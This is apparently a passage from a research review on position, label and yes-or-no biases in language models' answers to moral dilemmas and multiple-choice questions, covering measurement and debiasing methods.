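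Zhou and colleagues support the correction by showing that corrected scores differ less between A/B and C/D labels than text-swap scores do. An uncorrected average of the three swap rates already achieves much of this reduction. Across the ten open models in ambiguous scenarios, changing the labels shifts the text-swap rate by about 17 points on average and the uncorrected average by about 8.5. The correction also barely changes the headline results. The 12 models' uncorrected averages are 61.7% in ambiguous scenarios and 85.2% in clear ones, compared with published corrected figures of 60.7% and 84.8%. The three separate rates are far more useful than the single score because they show whether a model prefers a place or a letter.

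### Order effects on ordinary tests

Most research on option order uses exam questions, where errors are easy to count. In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) used the right answers to look for the best and worst order of options for every question. On a set of logic problems, GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 84% to 97%, and that of InstructGPT, an older model, from 25% to 99%. No ordinary shuffle would produce such extremes. The researchers conjectured that order matters when a model is uncertain between its top two or three options and a bias toward a certain place in the list then determines its choice.

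In *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024) shuffled the answers at random and counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in both the original order and a shuffled one. Scores fell by 6.2% for the instruction-tuned Llama-3-70B and by 27.2% for Falcon-40B. Some fall was almost certain, because a model can't get more questions right in both orders than in the original order alone.

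Newer models can be very consistent on easy tasks. *Maya a1* (2026) reports that gemma4-31b changed its answer under rotation on 0 to 2.4% of the items in three small classification tasks. Its accuracy there was about 97% or higher, so it was rarely uncertain which answer to choose. Models are far more likely to be uncertain on moral dilemmas.

### Where a preferred letter comes from

The swaps can show that a model prefers a letter, but not why. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) studied 20 models on three exam-style benchmarks. Moving every right answer to A raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy on MMLU from 53.1% to 68.2%, while moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%.

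They measured the bias by calculating how often a model finds the right answer at each letter, then taking the standard deviation of those rates. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, this was 5.5 points. Two experiments then separated letter from place:

- Shuffling the letters, so that the lines might run B, D, A, C, breaks the link between a letter and its usual place. The spread hardly changed, at 5.1 points.
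- Removing the letters and having the model write out its chosen option leaves only the place. The spread fell to 1.0.

Zheng and colleagues concluded that most of the bias comes from the letters. A model gives some letters a higher probability before it takes the options into account. Position bias was also present but varied between models; it was marginal in GPT-3.5 and still pronounced in LLaMA-30B. In two Llama-2 models, removing the letters slightly increased the overall bias on some tests, perhaps because the preference for certain letters had been offsetting a preference for certain positions.

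The second experiment, however, changes the answer format as well as the labels. The model writes out an option instead of returning a single letter, and that alone could make its answers more consistent. Zhou and colleagues' swaps avoid this problem because every prompt asks for a letter. In the ambiguous scenarios, changing an option's letter altered more answers than changing its place in eight of their 12 models, which fits the earlier conclusion. In the clear scenarios, this was not true of most of the models.

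Training data may contribute to the preference, since a model that has seen many exams with the answer C might come to favor C. It probably isn't the only cause, because models from one family, trained on the same data, favored different letters. Zheng and colleagues could only speculate that the data, its order, the size of the model and the training settings all interact. Within a single model, the preference was fairly similar across subjects, and their remedy relies on this similarity.

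### Dividing out the preference

The remedy, called PriDe, treats each answer as the product of two things: a prior preference for the letter and a belief about the option printed beside it. For letter $d_i$ and the option $o$ that it stands for in a given order,

$$P_{\text{observed}}(d_i) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(d_i)\cdot P_{\text{belief}}(o)$$

If a model answers a question under every rotation of the options, each option appears beside each letter equally often. Averaging the logarithms of the letters' probabilities over those rotations therefore gives every letter the same contribution from beliefs, and any remaining difference must come from the prior:

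$$P_{\text{prior}}(d_i) = \text{softmax}\big(\text{average of } \log P_{\text{observed}}(d_i)\big)$$

Dividing each observed probability by the prior, then rescaling so that the results add up to one, leaves the belief.

In the earlier averaging example, the confrontation led by two points and coming first added three. The plain average turned an 88% preference into 63%. A leads B by five points in the original order, where A is the confrontation, and by one point in the reversed order, where B is the confrontation. The prior therefore favors A by three points, the average of the two leads. Subtracting this leaves the confrontation two points ahead in both orders, which restores the 88%.

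Asking every question in every order takes a lot of computation, so PriDe does this for a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, then averages the priors and applies the result to the rest. It doesn't need correct answers, so researchers could use it on dilemmas. But it doesn't distinguish a preferred letter from a preferred place, because the prior contains both when A always comes first. Zheng and colleagues consider this convenient, since the method removes both at once. PriDe uses the probabilities of the first token. Wang and colleagues objected in 2024 that research on this bias had looked only at first tokens, and so couldn't show whether written answers shared it.

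The main weakness is the assumption that one prior fits every question. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested it on 41 open models and 12 benchmarks by splitting the usual measure of bias in two. If each option appears equally often at each letter, then

$$\text{unevenness of the letters chosen} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{skew}$$

The unevenness is the standard deviation, across letters, of each letter's share of all answers. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's choice changes when the options are reordered. The skew is calculated the same way as the unevenness, but only from those questions.

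Suppose one model changes its recommendation in 20 of 100 dilemmas when the options are swapped, and picks "A" both times in all 20. Another changes its recommendation in 60, picking "A" both times in 40 of them and "B" both times in 20. Each model answers "A" 60% of the time, so each has an unevenness of 0.1. That figure is the share of dilemmas in which the recommendation changes, multiplied by how far the share of those changes that favor "A" exceeds one half: 0.2 × 0.5 for the first model and 0.6 × 0.17 for the second. A researcher who looked only at how often the models answered "A" would rate them equally biased, although the second changes its recommendation three times as often.

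On tests with three or more options, PriDe reduced the model's skew toward particular letters by about a third but did not change the flip rate, which is how often its answer changed with the order. Multiplying each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order eliminated about a third of the flips. On some of those questions, the model now consistently chose a wrong answer. The share of questions that a model got wrong in every order rose by 6.2 points, while accuracy rose by only 2.8.

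When a dilemma has two actions, this multiplication makes flips impossible because both orders go into the same product. A study that combines the two orders should therefore report how often the answers differed beforehand. Otherwise, a model that picks by letter will look as consistent as one that picks the same action in both orders.

### Questions without content

Prompts without meaningful content can also reveal a model's preference for certain positions, because its beliefs don't affect the choice. In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) sent models many such prompts and recorded which positions they chose. They then placed correct answers more often in the positions a model seldom chose. In a preliminary test on Claude 3 Haiku, they removed the labels, randomized the order, or did both. Either change alone made the model's choices more evenly spread and lowered accuracy by at most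 three points. Both together cut accuracy from 67.6% to 23.8%, about the level of guessing. The researchers infer that the model had relied on shortcuts, but a drop this sudden could equally come from an error in how they matched unlabelled answers to options.

In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) built 1,000 questions out of random words, each with four options of random words and a randomly chosen "right" answer. Guessing should score about 25%, yet some models scored more than 95%. The prompt began with five answered examples, and when the researchers moved the right answers in the test to one letter, they moved the examples' answers to the same letter. The models copied the pattern, and GPT-OSS referred to the examples in its reasoning. When the researchers replaced the letters with dashes and had the models write out their answers in full, several models dropped to near 25%, although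 a few still scored about 50%.

GPT-3.5 improved in the moral scenarios when it was given examples. Examples may teach a model what the task is, but they can also introduce a new bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models did better overall with five examples, but DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Qwen3 models became more biased. It also reports that adding "Let's think step by step" reduced position bias in almost every model. Zheng and colleagues saw little benefit from this prompt in GPT-3.5 in 2023, so newer models may make better use of the reasoning.

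### Ten options and a "negligible" bias

Researchers now commonly balance the order of the options so that each appears equally often in each place. *CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2026) did this for 2,182 everyday dilemmas, each with ten possible answers, one for each of ten cultural regions. The 17 models tested, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, chose the Nordic answer most often, in 20.2% of cases, and the Eastern European answer least often, in 5.6%.

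They describe position bias as negligible. For each region, they took the cases in which a model chose that region's answer and compared the places where it had stood. Without any bias, each of the ten places would account for 10%. Their measure was Cramér's V,

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N(k-1)}}$$

where $N$ is the number of choices, $k$ the number of places, and $\chi^2$ adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. V ranged from 0.051 to 0.088, and by a common convention anything below 0.10 is negligible.

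But the first place accounted for up to 15.6% of a region's choices, more than one and a half times the 10% expected if place had no effect. With ten places, V would only just reach 0.10 even if the first place drew 19% of choices and the other nine shared the rest equally. For the Eastern European answers, the first place accounted for 15.5% of choices and the eighth for 6.4%, so a model was about 2.4 times as likely to choose the same answer when it came first as when it came eighth.

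The claim is fair for the comparison between regions. Each region's answers appeared equally often in every place, and a modest pull toward the first place can't explain why models chose Nordic answers more than three times as often as Eastern European ones. But the figures pool all 17 models, so opposite pulls in different models may have partly cancelled out. Balancing the order across thousands of prompts also doesn't remove the pull for someone who asks a model about one dilemma in one order. The pull was weakest for Nordic answers and strongest for Eastern European ones, so place mattered most for the answers that models chose least often.

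## Yes-or-no questions: the word, the place and the verdict

An option's place and letter can affect a model's answer to any question that lists two actions. In a compare prompt, the model also has to answer "yes" or "no", and those words have meanings of their own. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* that most of the models they tested leaned toward "no" in moral dilemmas. Such a model can give opposite advice when the question asks about the opposite action.

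### A lean toward "no"

The paper, published in PNAS, reports four studies. In the first, Cheung and colleagues compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the greater good. In the other dilemmas, which set cost-benefit reasoning against a moral rule, the models usually endorsed doing nothing over acting. People have this omission bias too, but the models had it more strongly.

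If the question is "Should I do it?", a model that prefers inaction and a model that prefers saying "no" give the same reply. To tell them apart, a researcher has to reword the question so that "no" means acting. In the second study, with 474 participants, the models again favored inaction, and most of them also leaned toward "no" whether it meant acting or not acting. Both biases also appeared in the third study, with 491 participants, which used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

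The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, and reports that GPT-4o was an exception to the lean toward "no". The researchers asked the models both to give advice and to answer as a research participant would. Newer models have since replaced all of them.

People's answers also shifted when the framing of the question changed, by about 12 percentage points on average in the human data (Huang, 2026, *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*). But these shifts did not consistently favor "no", so people did not show the same bias as the models. Cheung told 404 Media that the models' lean was "quite surprising" for that reason.

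In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning for chatbot use and concluded that this training was the likely source of both biases. If so, the details of the training must matter a great deal. Huang later tested five Anthropic models without reasoning and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned very strongly toward "no", while the newer Claude Sonnet 5 leaned only slightly toward "yes", if at all.

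### Three causes behind one word

Suppose a model answers "no" when asked whether it approves of confronting the unfaithful brother, and "no" again when asked whether it opposes confronting him. Something other than the two actions has affected at least one answer, but we can't tell what from these two questions. In a prompt that ends "answer yes or no", the reply "no" is a particular word, the option printed last, and the verdict that rejects what the question proposed. All three are still true of "no" when the question is reversed.

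Asking the same question many times would have added little information, because in Huang's first round of tests the better-behaved models gave the same answer on every repetition in 82 to 92% of cases.

The three causes can be distinguished only by changing the prompt. The table shows how a model with no leaning either way on the brother's case would answer if only one of the three causes affected it.

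| What pulls the model | "yes or no" | "no or yes" | "A for no or B for yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "no" | no | no | No pull either way |
| The last option | no | yes | B, meaning yes |
| The negative verdict | no | no | A, meaning no |

Swapping the order of the printed options separates the effect of being last from the effects of the word and the verdict. Replacing "yes" and "no" with letters then separates the word from the verdict. A model may prefer one letter, however, so the test also has to swap what the letters mean.

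### Crossing the verb with the order

Huang combined all of these changes in a test of 20 dilemmas, 19 of them taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues. They cover subjects such as assisted suicide, an overfull lifeboat and the killing of a tyrant. Huang put them to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the summer of 2026. Most of the models ran with several amounts of reasoning, which made 23 configurations, and there were 1,353,104 trials in total. Some models refused to answer the two dilemmas about a vet, so the main comparisons use only the other 18.

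The first version of the paper, from July 2026, concluded that none of the leading models it tested was biased toward a verdict as such. In a revised version, retitled *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang tested more models and found one that had this bias. The results below come from the revised version unless stated otherwise.

The basic unit is a pair of prompts that differ in one word. One asks "Do you APPROVE" of an action and the other asks "Do you OPPOSE" it, and both allow only "yes" or "no". Let $p_A$ be the probability that the model sides with the confrontation when the prompt contains "approve", which means answering "yes". Let $p_O$ be the same probability when the prompt contains "oppose", where siding with the confrontation means answering "no". Then

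$$\text{stance} = p_A + p_O - 1, \qquad \text{bias} = p_A - p_O$$

The stance and the bias both run from −1 to 1. Swapping $p_A$ and $p_O$ leaves the stance unchanged but reverses the sign of the bias, so the stance is the symmetric part of the pair and the bias is the antisymmetric part.

Suppose the model sides with the confrontation 50% of the time under "approve" and 90% of the time under "oppose". Its stance is 0.5 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.4, a moderate preference for confronting the brother. Its bias is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, which means it leans toward "no". The stance and bias are the same size only because of the numbers chosen. The model said "yes" to 50% of the "approve" questions and 10% of the "oppose" questions. Without bias, these two percentages would add up to 100%, as 50% and 50% or 70% and 30% do.

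Huang then runs each pair in both printed orders. If $w$ is the pull that goes with the answer word and $o$ the pull toward the option printed first, the bias is

$$b_{\text{yes or no}} = w + o, \qquad b_{\text{no or yes}} = w - o$$

so half the sum of the two gives $w$ and half the difference gives $o$. The apparent bias, which is what a researcher sees with the usual "yes or no", is exactly the sum of the two parts.

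Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had an apparent bias of −0.91, the largest in the study. It answered "no" about 95% of the time across "approve" and "oppose" questions combined. Of the −0.91, −0.70 was associated with the word and −0.21 with the place, in this case a tendency to choose the option printed last. By the formula, the bias would still be large, at −0.48, if the options were ordered "no or yes".

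For Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, the parts were −0.40 and −0.33, so the same change of order would reduce its bias from −0.74 to −0.07. Haiku and Sonnet 4.5 look similarly biased in the usual order, but with "no or yes" Haiku would look almost unbiased and Sonnet 4.5 strongly biased.

Huang calculates the parts from complete sets of four matching prompts, but only 43% of Sonnet 4.5's sets were complete because many of its replies did not fit the required format. The 95% interval for its apparent bias runs from −0.98 to −0.80, but doesn't allow for the possibility that the unusable answers would have been different. Outright refusals don't explain the biases, since the largest ones occurred in configurations that refused less than 1% of the time.

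### Letters in place of "yes" and "no"

The part of a model's bias toward "no" that follows the word could be a preference for the word itself or for rejecting what the question proposes. To separate these possibilities, Huang replaced the words with neutral labels. One version asks for "A" for yes or "B" for no, and another swaps the letters' meanings. Each appears in both printed orders and with both verbs, making eight prompts.

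Each answer gets a value $y$, which is +1 for an affirmative verdict and −1 for a negative one, whatever letter stands for it. Three more values describe the prompt: $v$ is +1 for "approve" and −1 for "oppose", $g$ is +1 when "A" means yes and −1 when it means no, and $o$ is +1 when the affirmative option comes first and −1 when it comes last. Averages over the eight prompts then give four separate quantities:

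$$\text{verdict attachment} = \overline{y}, \quad \text{stance} = \overline{vy}, \quad \text{label bias} = \overline{gy}, \quad \text{position bias} = \overline{oy}$$

Verdict attachment is a model's remaining tendency to choose the affirmative verdict after verbs, labels and places are balanced. A model that judges only the action will give the affirmative verdict for one verb and the negative verdict for the other, so its verdict attachment is zero.

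The table gives results for some of the configurations. A minus sign means a lean toward "no" in the columns for the apparent bias and the word, toward the last option in the column for place, and toward the negative verdict in the last column.

| Model and reasoning | Apparent bias | Word | Place | Verdict attachment, A/B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, off | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
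| Claude Sonnet 4.5, on | −0.22 | −0.15 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, off | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5, off | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, none | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, none | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high | −0.03 | −0.06 | +0.03 | −0.02 |

Sonnet 4.5's lean toward "no" disappeared when it answered in letters, so a general tendency to reject proposals can't explain that lean. Instead, the model favored the letter B, with a label bias of −0.40. Opus 5 without reasoning behaved similarly, with a label bias of −0.32. The letter results for Sonnet 4.5 rest on only 11 dilemmas because many of its answers were unusable.

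OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna showed the opposite pattern. It looked almost free of bias when answering "yes" or "no", but when answering with letters it gave the affirmative verdict about 71% of the time. Combined with its stance, this means it affirmed "approve" in about 57% of cases and "oppose" in about 85%. These figures add up to 142%, whereas a consistent judge's could not exceed 100%. People show a similar tendency to agree with whatever a question says, which survey researchers call acquiescence.

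Luna's verdict attachment was nearly the same when the numerals 1 and 2 (+0.38) or plus and minus signs (+0.39) replaced the letters, so it doesn't depend on the letters. The result is less clear for Claude Sonnet 5, whose verdict attachment without reasoning was +0.26 with letters and +0.25 with numerals, but −0.10 with plus and minus signs.

It is unclear why Luna's lean did not appear when the answers were "yes" and "no". An equally strong preference for the word "no" might have canceled it. But when Huang used Chinese words for "yes" and "no" as labels, with their meanings balanced, Luna showed hardly any preference for either word (+0.02) and kept a verdict attachment of +0.36. English words may work differently. The lean may also come from the extra step of translating a verdict into a label. The letter prompts don't remove the answer words entirely, because they define each letter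 as "yes" or "no".

Huang tried 13 pairs of labels, ranging from arbitrary symbols to real answer words in four languages. On average, labels that conveyed "yes" and "no" more clearly biased answers more strongly, though there were exceptions. For Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the difference in bias between answer words and arbitrary labels was 0.37. In two small open models, from Alibaba and Nvidia, the direction of the bias changed from one language to another. Uneven training text across languages might explain that change, which a dislike of the meaning "no" would not easily produce.

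### Recasting the whole question

Swapping "approve" and "oppose" is only one way to reverse a question. Cheung and colleagues instead swapped the whole question, which in the running example would mean asking "Should she confront him?" and then "Should she keep the secret?" Huang repeated the forced-choice tests with this kind of swap on three configurations, all without reasoning.

| Model | What Huang measured | Approve and oppose | Whole question recast |
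|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Apparent bias | −0.74 | −0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apparent bias | −0.91 | −0.96 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Verdict attachment, A/B | +0.42 | +0.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Pull that goes with the word | −0.03 | −0.29 |

The two Claude models leaned even more heavily toward "no". In a further comparison, which used the closing questions from the original study or new ones in the same style, Sonnet 4.5 said "no" to both questions more often than it said "yes" to both, by 86 percentage points. For Haiku the gap was 58 points. The bias that Cheung and colleagues found in older models was therefore still present in both Claude models in 2026.

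Luna's verdict attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, depending on the labels, and none of these values is clearly different from zero. Luna leaned toward "no" instead, which it had not done with the first pair of verbs. The +0.42 effect is real for the approve-and-oppose prompts, since it was reproduced with three sets of labels, but it is not a general habit of agreeing. The verb "oppose" may be part of the cause. Affirming "oppose" raises an objection, while affirming "keep the secret" recommends an action, and Luna may affirm objections more readily.

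### What reasoning changed

Apparent bias shrank in all three models when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Sonnet 4.5's went from −0.91 to −0.22 with a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens, Opus 5's from −0.32 to −0.04 at its maximum setting, and Haiku's from −0.74 to −0.42. Reasoning also removed Sonnet 4.5's extra pull toward answer words over arbitrary labels (from 0.37 to −0.01).

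Reasoning had the opposite effect on GPT-5.4 mini, which had no measurable lean without it but leaned toward "yes" by 0.19 with a little reasoning and by 0.11 with a lot. Luna's small apparent bias hardly changed, but its verdict attachment with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then to +0.23 as reasoning increased. The last figure, at high effort, means it still gave the affirmative verdict about 61% of the time.

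A model may reason very little even when reasoning is turned on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept most of its bias when given a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens (−0.27 before, −0.21 after), but it used a median of only seven tokens. At low effort, it wrote no reasoning in 96.5% of calls. At its maximum setting, it used a median of 656 tokens and had a bias of −0.18. The results at the lower settings therefore don't show that reasoning fails to help, because the model did hardly any.

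### Why the bias appears at near-ties

Huang also measured each model's stance by asking for ratings instead of yes-or-no answers. In a typical prompt, the model is asked to rate how morally acceptable an action is on a scale from 0 to 10. The 24 versions of this question vary the scale, the key word ("acceptable", "right" or "should"), which way the numbers run, and whether the model rates the action or its alternative. The stance, $\theta$, is the average difference between the ratings of the action and the alternative, scaled to run from −1 to 1. If a model gave the confrontation 7 out of 10 and the secret 4, that pair would contribute 0.3 to the average.

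The ratings were fairly steady. Depending on the configuration, the stance on a dilemma typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between versions of the rating question, while the stances on different dilemmas spread over at least 1.35 units of the two-unit scale. That spread matters because a model that gives every dilemma about the same rating will also vary little between versions. Without reasoning, Nvidia's small open model, Nemotron 3 Nano, also varied by only 0.20, but it rated nearly every dilemma close to the middle.

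With these ratings, Huang fits a model of how a stance turns into a forced answer:

$$p_\pm = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities of siding with the action under the two prompts of a pair. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The susceptibility, $m$, is how far changing the prompt shifts the model along its own moral scale. A smaller $s$ means a more decisive model, whose answers switch from nearly always "secret" to nearly always "confront" within a narrower range of stances.

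The next table shows this calculation for an invented model with $m = -0.22$ and $s = 0.2$. The second row matches the earlier example of 50% and 90%.

| Stance on confronting him | Sides with it, "approve" | Sides with it, "oppose" | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 75% | −0.50 |
| 0.22 | 50% | 90% | −0.40 |
| 0.6 | 87% | 98% | −0.11 |
| 0.9 | 97% | Nearly 100% | −0.03 |

The bias is equally strong in every row, but its effect on the probability varies. When the model is nearly undecided, the bias determines its answer. When the model strongly favors confronting the brother, both prompts give that option a probability of almost 100%, so the bias barely changes it. The average change over many dilemmas therefore depends on which dilemmas the researcher picked, and a set full of easy cases would make this model look unbiased.

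The size of $m$ determines how close to zero a stance must be for the pull to matter. When Sonnet 4.5 answers without reasoning, Huang puts its susceptibility to the answer word at −0.70. A shift that large could leave only dilemmas near the ends of the scale unaffected, and Huang counts all 18 as close enough to a tie to be affected.

The formula also changes how the results on reasoning should be interpreted. At an exact tie, the bias is $\tanh(m/2s)$, which depends only on the ratio of $m$ to $s$. When Haiku reasoned, its $m$ for the answer word shrank by 59%, but its $s$ shrank about as much. The ratio moved from −1.11 to −1.21, and the fitted bias at a tie moved from about −0.50 to −0.54. Reasoning made Haiku's answers more decisive, so fewer dilemmas were close enough for the pull to matter, but it did not reduce the bias in those that were still close.

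Huang tested the formula's predictions on ten new dilemmas, five of them about AI. Huang calculated the predictions for Haiku from its ratings of the new dilemmas and the values of $m$ and $s$ from the old ones, and fixed these predictions before reading any forced-choice answers. The predicted pull toward the word "no" was −0.44, and the observed pull was −0.49. The predicted pull toward the last place was −0.37, and the observed pull was −0.32.

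These averages are close, but the formula's predictions for single dilemmas correlated only weakly with the results (0.20 for the word and 0.39 for the place), so errors in both directions must have partly canceled in the averages. Assuming that the old average would hold again would have predicted the pull of the place better than the formula did. There is good support for the general shape, with large biases at near-ties and small ones elsewhere, but not for using $m$ and $s$ to forecast how a model will answer a particular person's dilemma.

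### Three ways to get a bias near zero

A bias near zero is good news only if a pull had a chance to show, and Huang's data contain three quite different cases.

GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning comes closest to real robustness. Seventeen of its 18 dilemmas were close enough to a tie for a pull from the answer word to matter, yet its fitted susceptibility was only −0.03. The interval runs from −0.12 to +0.09, so a small pull remains possible. Sonnet 4.5 also faced almost nothing but near-ties but did lean toward "no", so near-ties can reveal a pull without causing it.

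Gemini 3 Flash's ratings were saturated, with many of the dilemmas rated at extremes. With letters as labels, it sided with the costly action about 91% of the time. In a dilemma set in Rwanda, the other models were strongly against the action, but Gemini rated it +0.99 and defended that judgment in its written explanations by weighing the consequences. Because Gemini was nearly undecided on so few dilemmas, its apparent bias of −0.03 is little evidence of how easily a change of prompt could change its answers, and Huang treats its fitted susceptibility as poorly determined.

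Luna is the third case, with a near-zero result despite a strong lean. The lean appeared only when the labels changed. Even averaging over "approve" and "oppose" and over both printed orders would not have revealed it.

Even GPT-5.4 mini, the robust case, looks weaker after such a change. With letters, it had a verdict attachment of +0.22. With the labels "I do" and "I do not", it had a pull of −0.55 toward "I do not", though "yes" and "no" had no such effect on it. Its robustness is limited to "yes" and "no", so a researcher who tested only that pair would miss the pull.

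### Answers in the model's own words

If the answer format causes the bias, a researcher can avoid it by asking an open-ended question. Huang also asked the models to state in their own words the single action they would take, and told them not to answer with yes, no or a letter. The prompt listed no options, so the models had no first line or last word to favor. Other language models then read each reply and recorded which of the two actions the answering model chose, or that it chose neither.

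This shifts the difficulty to interpreting the replies, so Huang used readers from two model families, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored. In all 159 disagreements, one family classified the reply as a choice and the other as no choice, so they never assigned a reply to opposite actions. Swapping the order of the two actions shown to the readers changed none of 2,257 readings, and using neutral labels changed none of 1,123.

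Huang checked 120 of the hardest replies without seeing the readers' decisions. When Huang and a reader both thought a reply chose an action, they almost always agreed on which one. They agreed less often on whether the reply made a choice at all. Huang agreed with one reader on this in 88% of cases and with the other in 78%. Huang had picked borderline replies on purpose, so there should be less disagreement about ordinary ones.

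Both families found a clear choice in 97.5% of 23,035 replies across 21 configurations. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva got a much lower rate from Reddit posts without instructions, where about a fifth of the replies contained no verdict. The prompts explain much of the gap, because at least one of Huang's twelve versions begins "You must decide." Asking for free text removes the labels, but the wording of the prompt can still push a model into taking a side.

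The choices in free text followed the ratings closely, with a median correlation of 0.87. The stance from yes-or-no questions correlated with free text equally well once the bias was averaged out. A balanced set of yes-or-no questions can therefore rank the dilemmas in roughly the same order, from the most to the least acceptable action. For a researcher who can ask only one question per dilemma, free text looks safer, since a single yes-or-no answer includes the whole apparent bias. Free text requires a second model call for every answer, though, and still needs repetition to show how close the choice was.

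### Familiar dilemmas and imperfect opposites

All of this assumes that "approve" and "oppose" are opposites, which they may not be. Someone who is neutral about the confrontation can honestly say "no" to both, as with the compare prompts of Yuan and colleagues. A lean toward "no" could then be neutrality that is wrongly scored as bias.

Huang acknowledges that forced answers can't fully settle whether the models are neutral, but several results count against neutrality. A neutral model should deny both verbs as readily in letters as in words, yet Sonnet 4.5's lean toward the negative verdict vanished when it answered in letters. It also said "no" to both questions when Huang recast them, but someone who must choose between confronting the brother and keeping the secret can't reject both. In free text, models nearly always picked a side. Neutrality also can't explain Luna's answers, since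 Luna affirmed both verbs.

The dilemmas are a bigger limitation. Nineteen of the 20 come from a published study that also printed people's answers, so both may have been in the models' training data. This could explain why most models ranked the dilemmas in a similar order, and perhaps why their ratings were so steady. It is less of a problem for the biases, because both prompts in a pair contain the same dilemma and any familiarity applies equally to each. Most of the dilemmas are also drastic choices about life and death, and nobody has yet run these tests on dilemmas about quarrels or family secrets.

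Each comparison rests on at most 18 dilemmas, so the small figures are also uncertain. Huang's simulations suggest that the 95% intervals contain the true value about 90% of the time on average, and only 63% in the worst case. This doesn't cast doubt on a result like −0.91, but where the measured bias is 0.03 or 0.05, the true bias could easily be zero.

A model's results may also change while its name stays the same. Huang put the same questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6, without reasoning, in June and August 2026. One measure of its response to printed order shrank by about half, from −0.18 to −0.09, while its bias between "approve" and "oppose" was −0.273 both times. Anthropic says that it doesn't alter a released model's parameters, although the software around the model can change. Huang couldn't tell what had caused the difference.

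## Rewording the dilemma itself

The tests described so far change the options, the labels or the question, but not the story. People who ask a chatbot for advice also vary how they tell the story. The woman with the unfaithful brother might write that he is "cheating" or "seeing someone", mention that she slept badly, or add what she hopes to hear. A model that passes every reversal test could still give her different advice for each version, and whether that would be a fault depends on what she changed.

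### When two wordings ask the same question

Two wordings of a dilemma are equivalent if no difference between them could justify a different answer. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) defines moral robustness similarly. A robust model's reasoning changes in response to a new harm or a violated right, but not in response to small talk. In the paper's example, someone who has promised to meet a friend for coffee should go, unless they learn on the way that their child has had a medical emergency.

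To apply the criterion, a researcher has to compare the facts stated or implied in each wording, the actions available, the question about those actions, and any information about the person asking.

| Change | Example | Could it justify different advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A line of symbols between instructions and story | No |
| Paraphrase | "Cheating on his wife" becomes "being unfaithful to his wife" | No, if the implied facts stay the same |
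| Trivial detail | She finds out on a Tuesday instead of a Sunday | No |
| Point of view | "My brother" becomes "a woman's brother" | Rarely, though tone can carry information |
| What is asked | "Should I tell her?" becomes "Is it permissible to tell her?" | Yes |
| Unrelated passage | She walked past rotting rubbish that morning | Hardly, unless the question is what she is likely to do |
| Pressure | "I would rather keep the secret" | Sometimes |

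People can dispute the last column because it contains moral judgments. Shaw and colleagues, who tested unrelated passages, acknowledge that moral irrelevance is subjective and depends on context. Small changes can also add up. "Having an affair" is close to "seeing someone", which is close to "spending time with someone", but the last phrase no longer implies that the brother is unfaithful.

Tennant and colleagues compare a model that changes its verdict for no good reason to one that says 3 + 1 is 4 but 1 + 3 is 5. The comparison is a little harsh, because an evenly balanced dilemma, unlike a sum, may have two acceptable answers.

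### The text around the dilemma

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, changed prompts in ways that mostly should not affect the answer. They gave four open models 50,000 Moral Machine dilemmas, in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. They used 16 prompt forms, combining eight templates with two sets of labels, "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". The table shows how often Llama-3.1-70B, the most consistent of the four, gave a different answer from its original one in prompts that kept the "Case" labels.

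| Change to the prompt | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Double bars between instructions and dilemma | 10.9% |
| "Respond with one word only" becomes "Can you respond with one word only?" | 11.3% |
| "Never ever start your response with 'I'" added | 11.7% |
| "Better for autonomous driving" becomes "better for you" | 13.9% |
| Contents of the two cases exchanged | 19.3% |
| Labels of the two cases exchanged | 36.7% |

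The models ran at temperature 0.6, so their answers could vary between runs of the same prompt. The comparison doesn't show how often this happens with the original prompt, so ordinary variation may account for part of the 11%.

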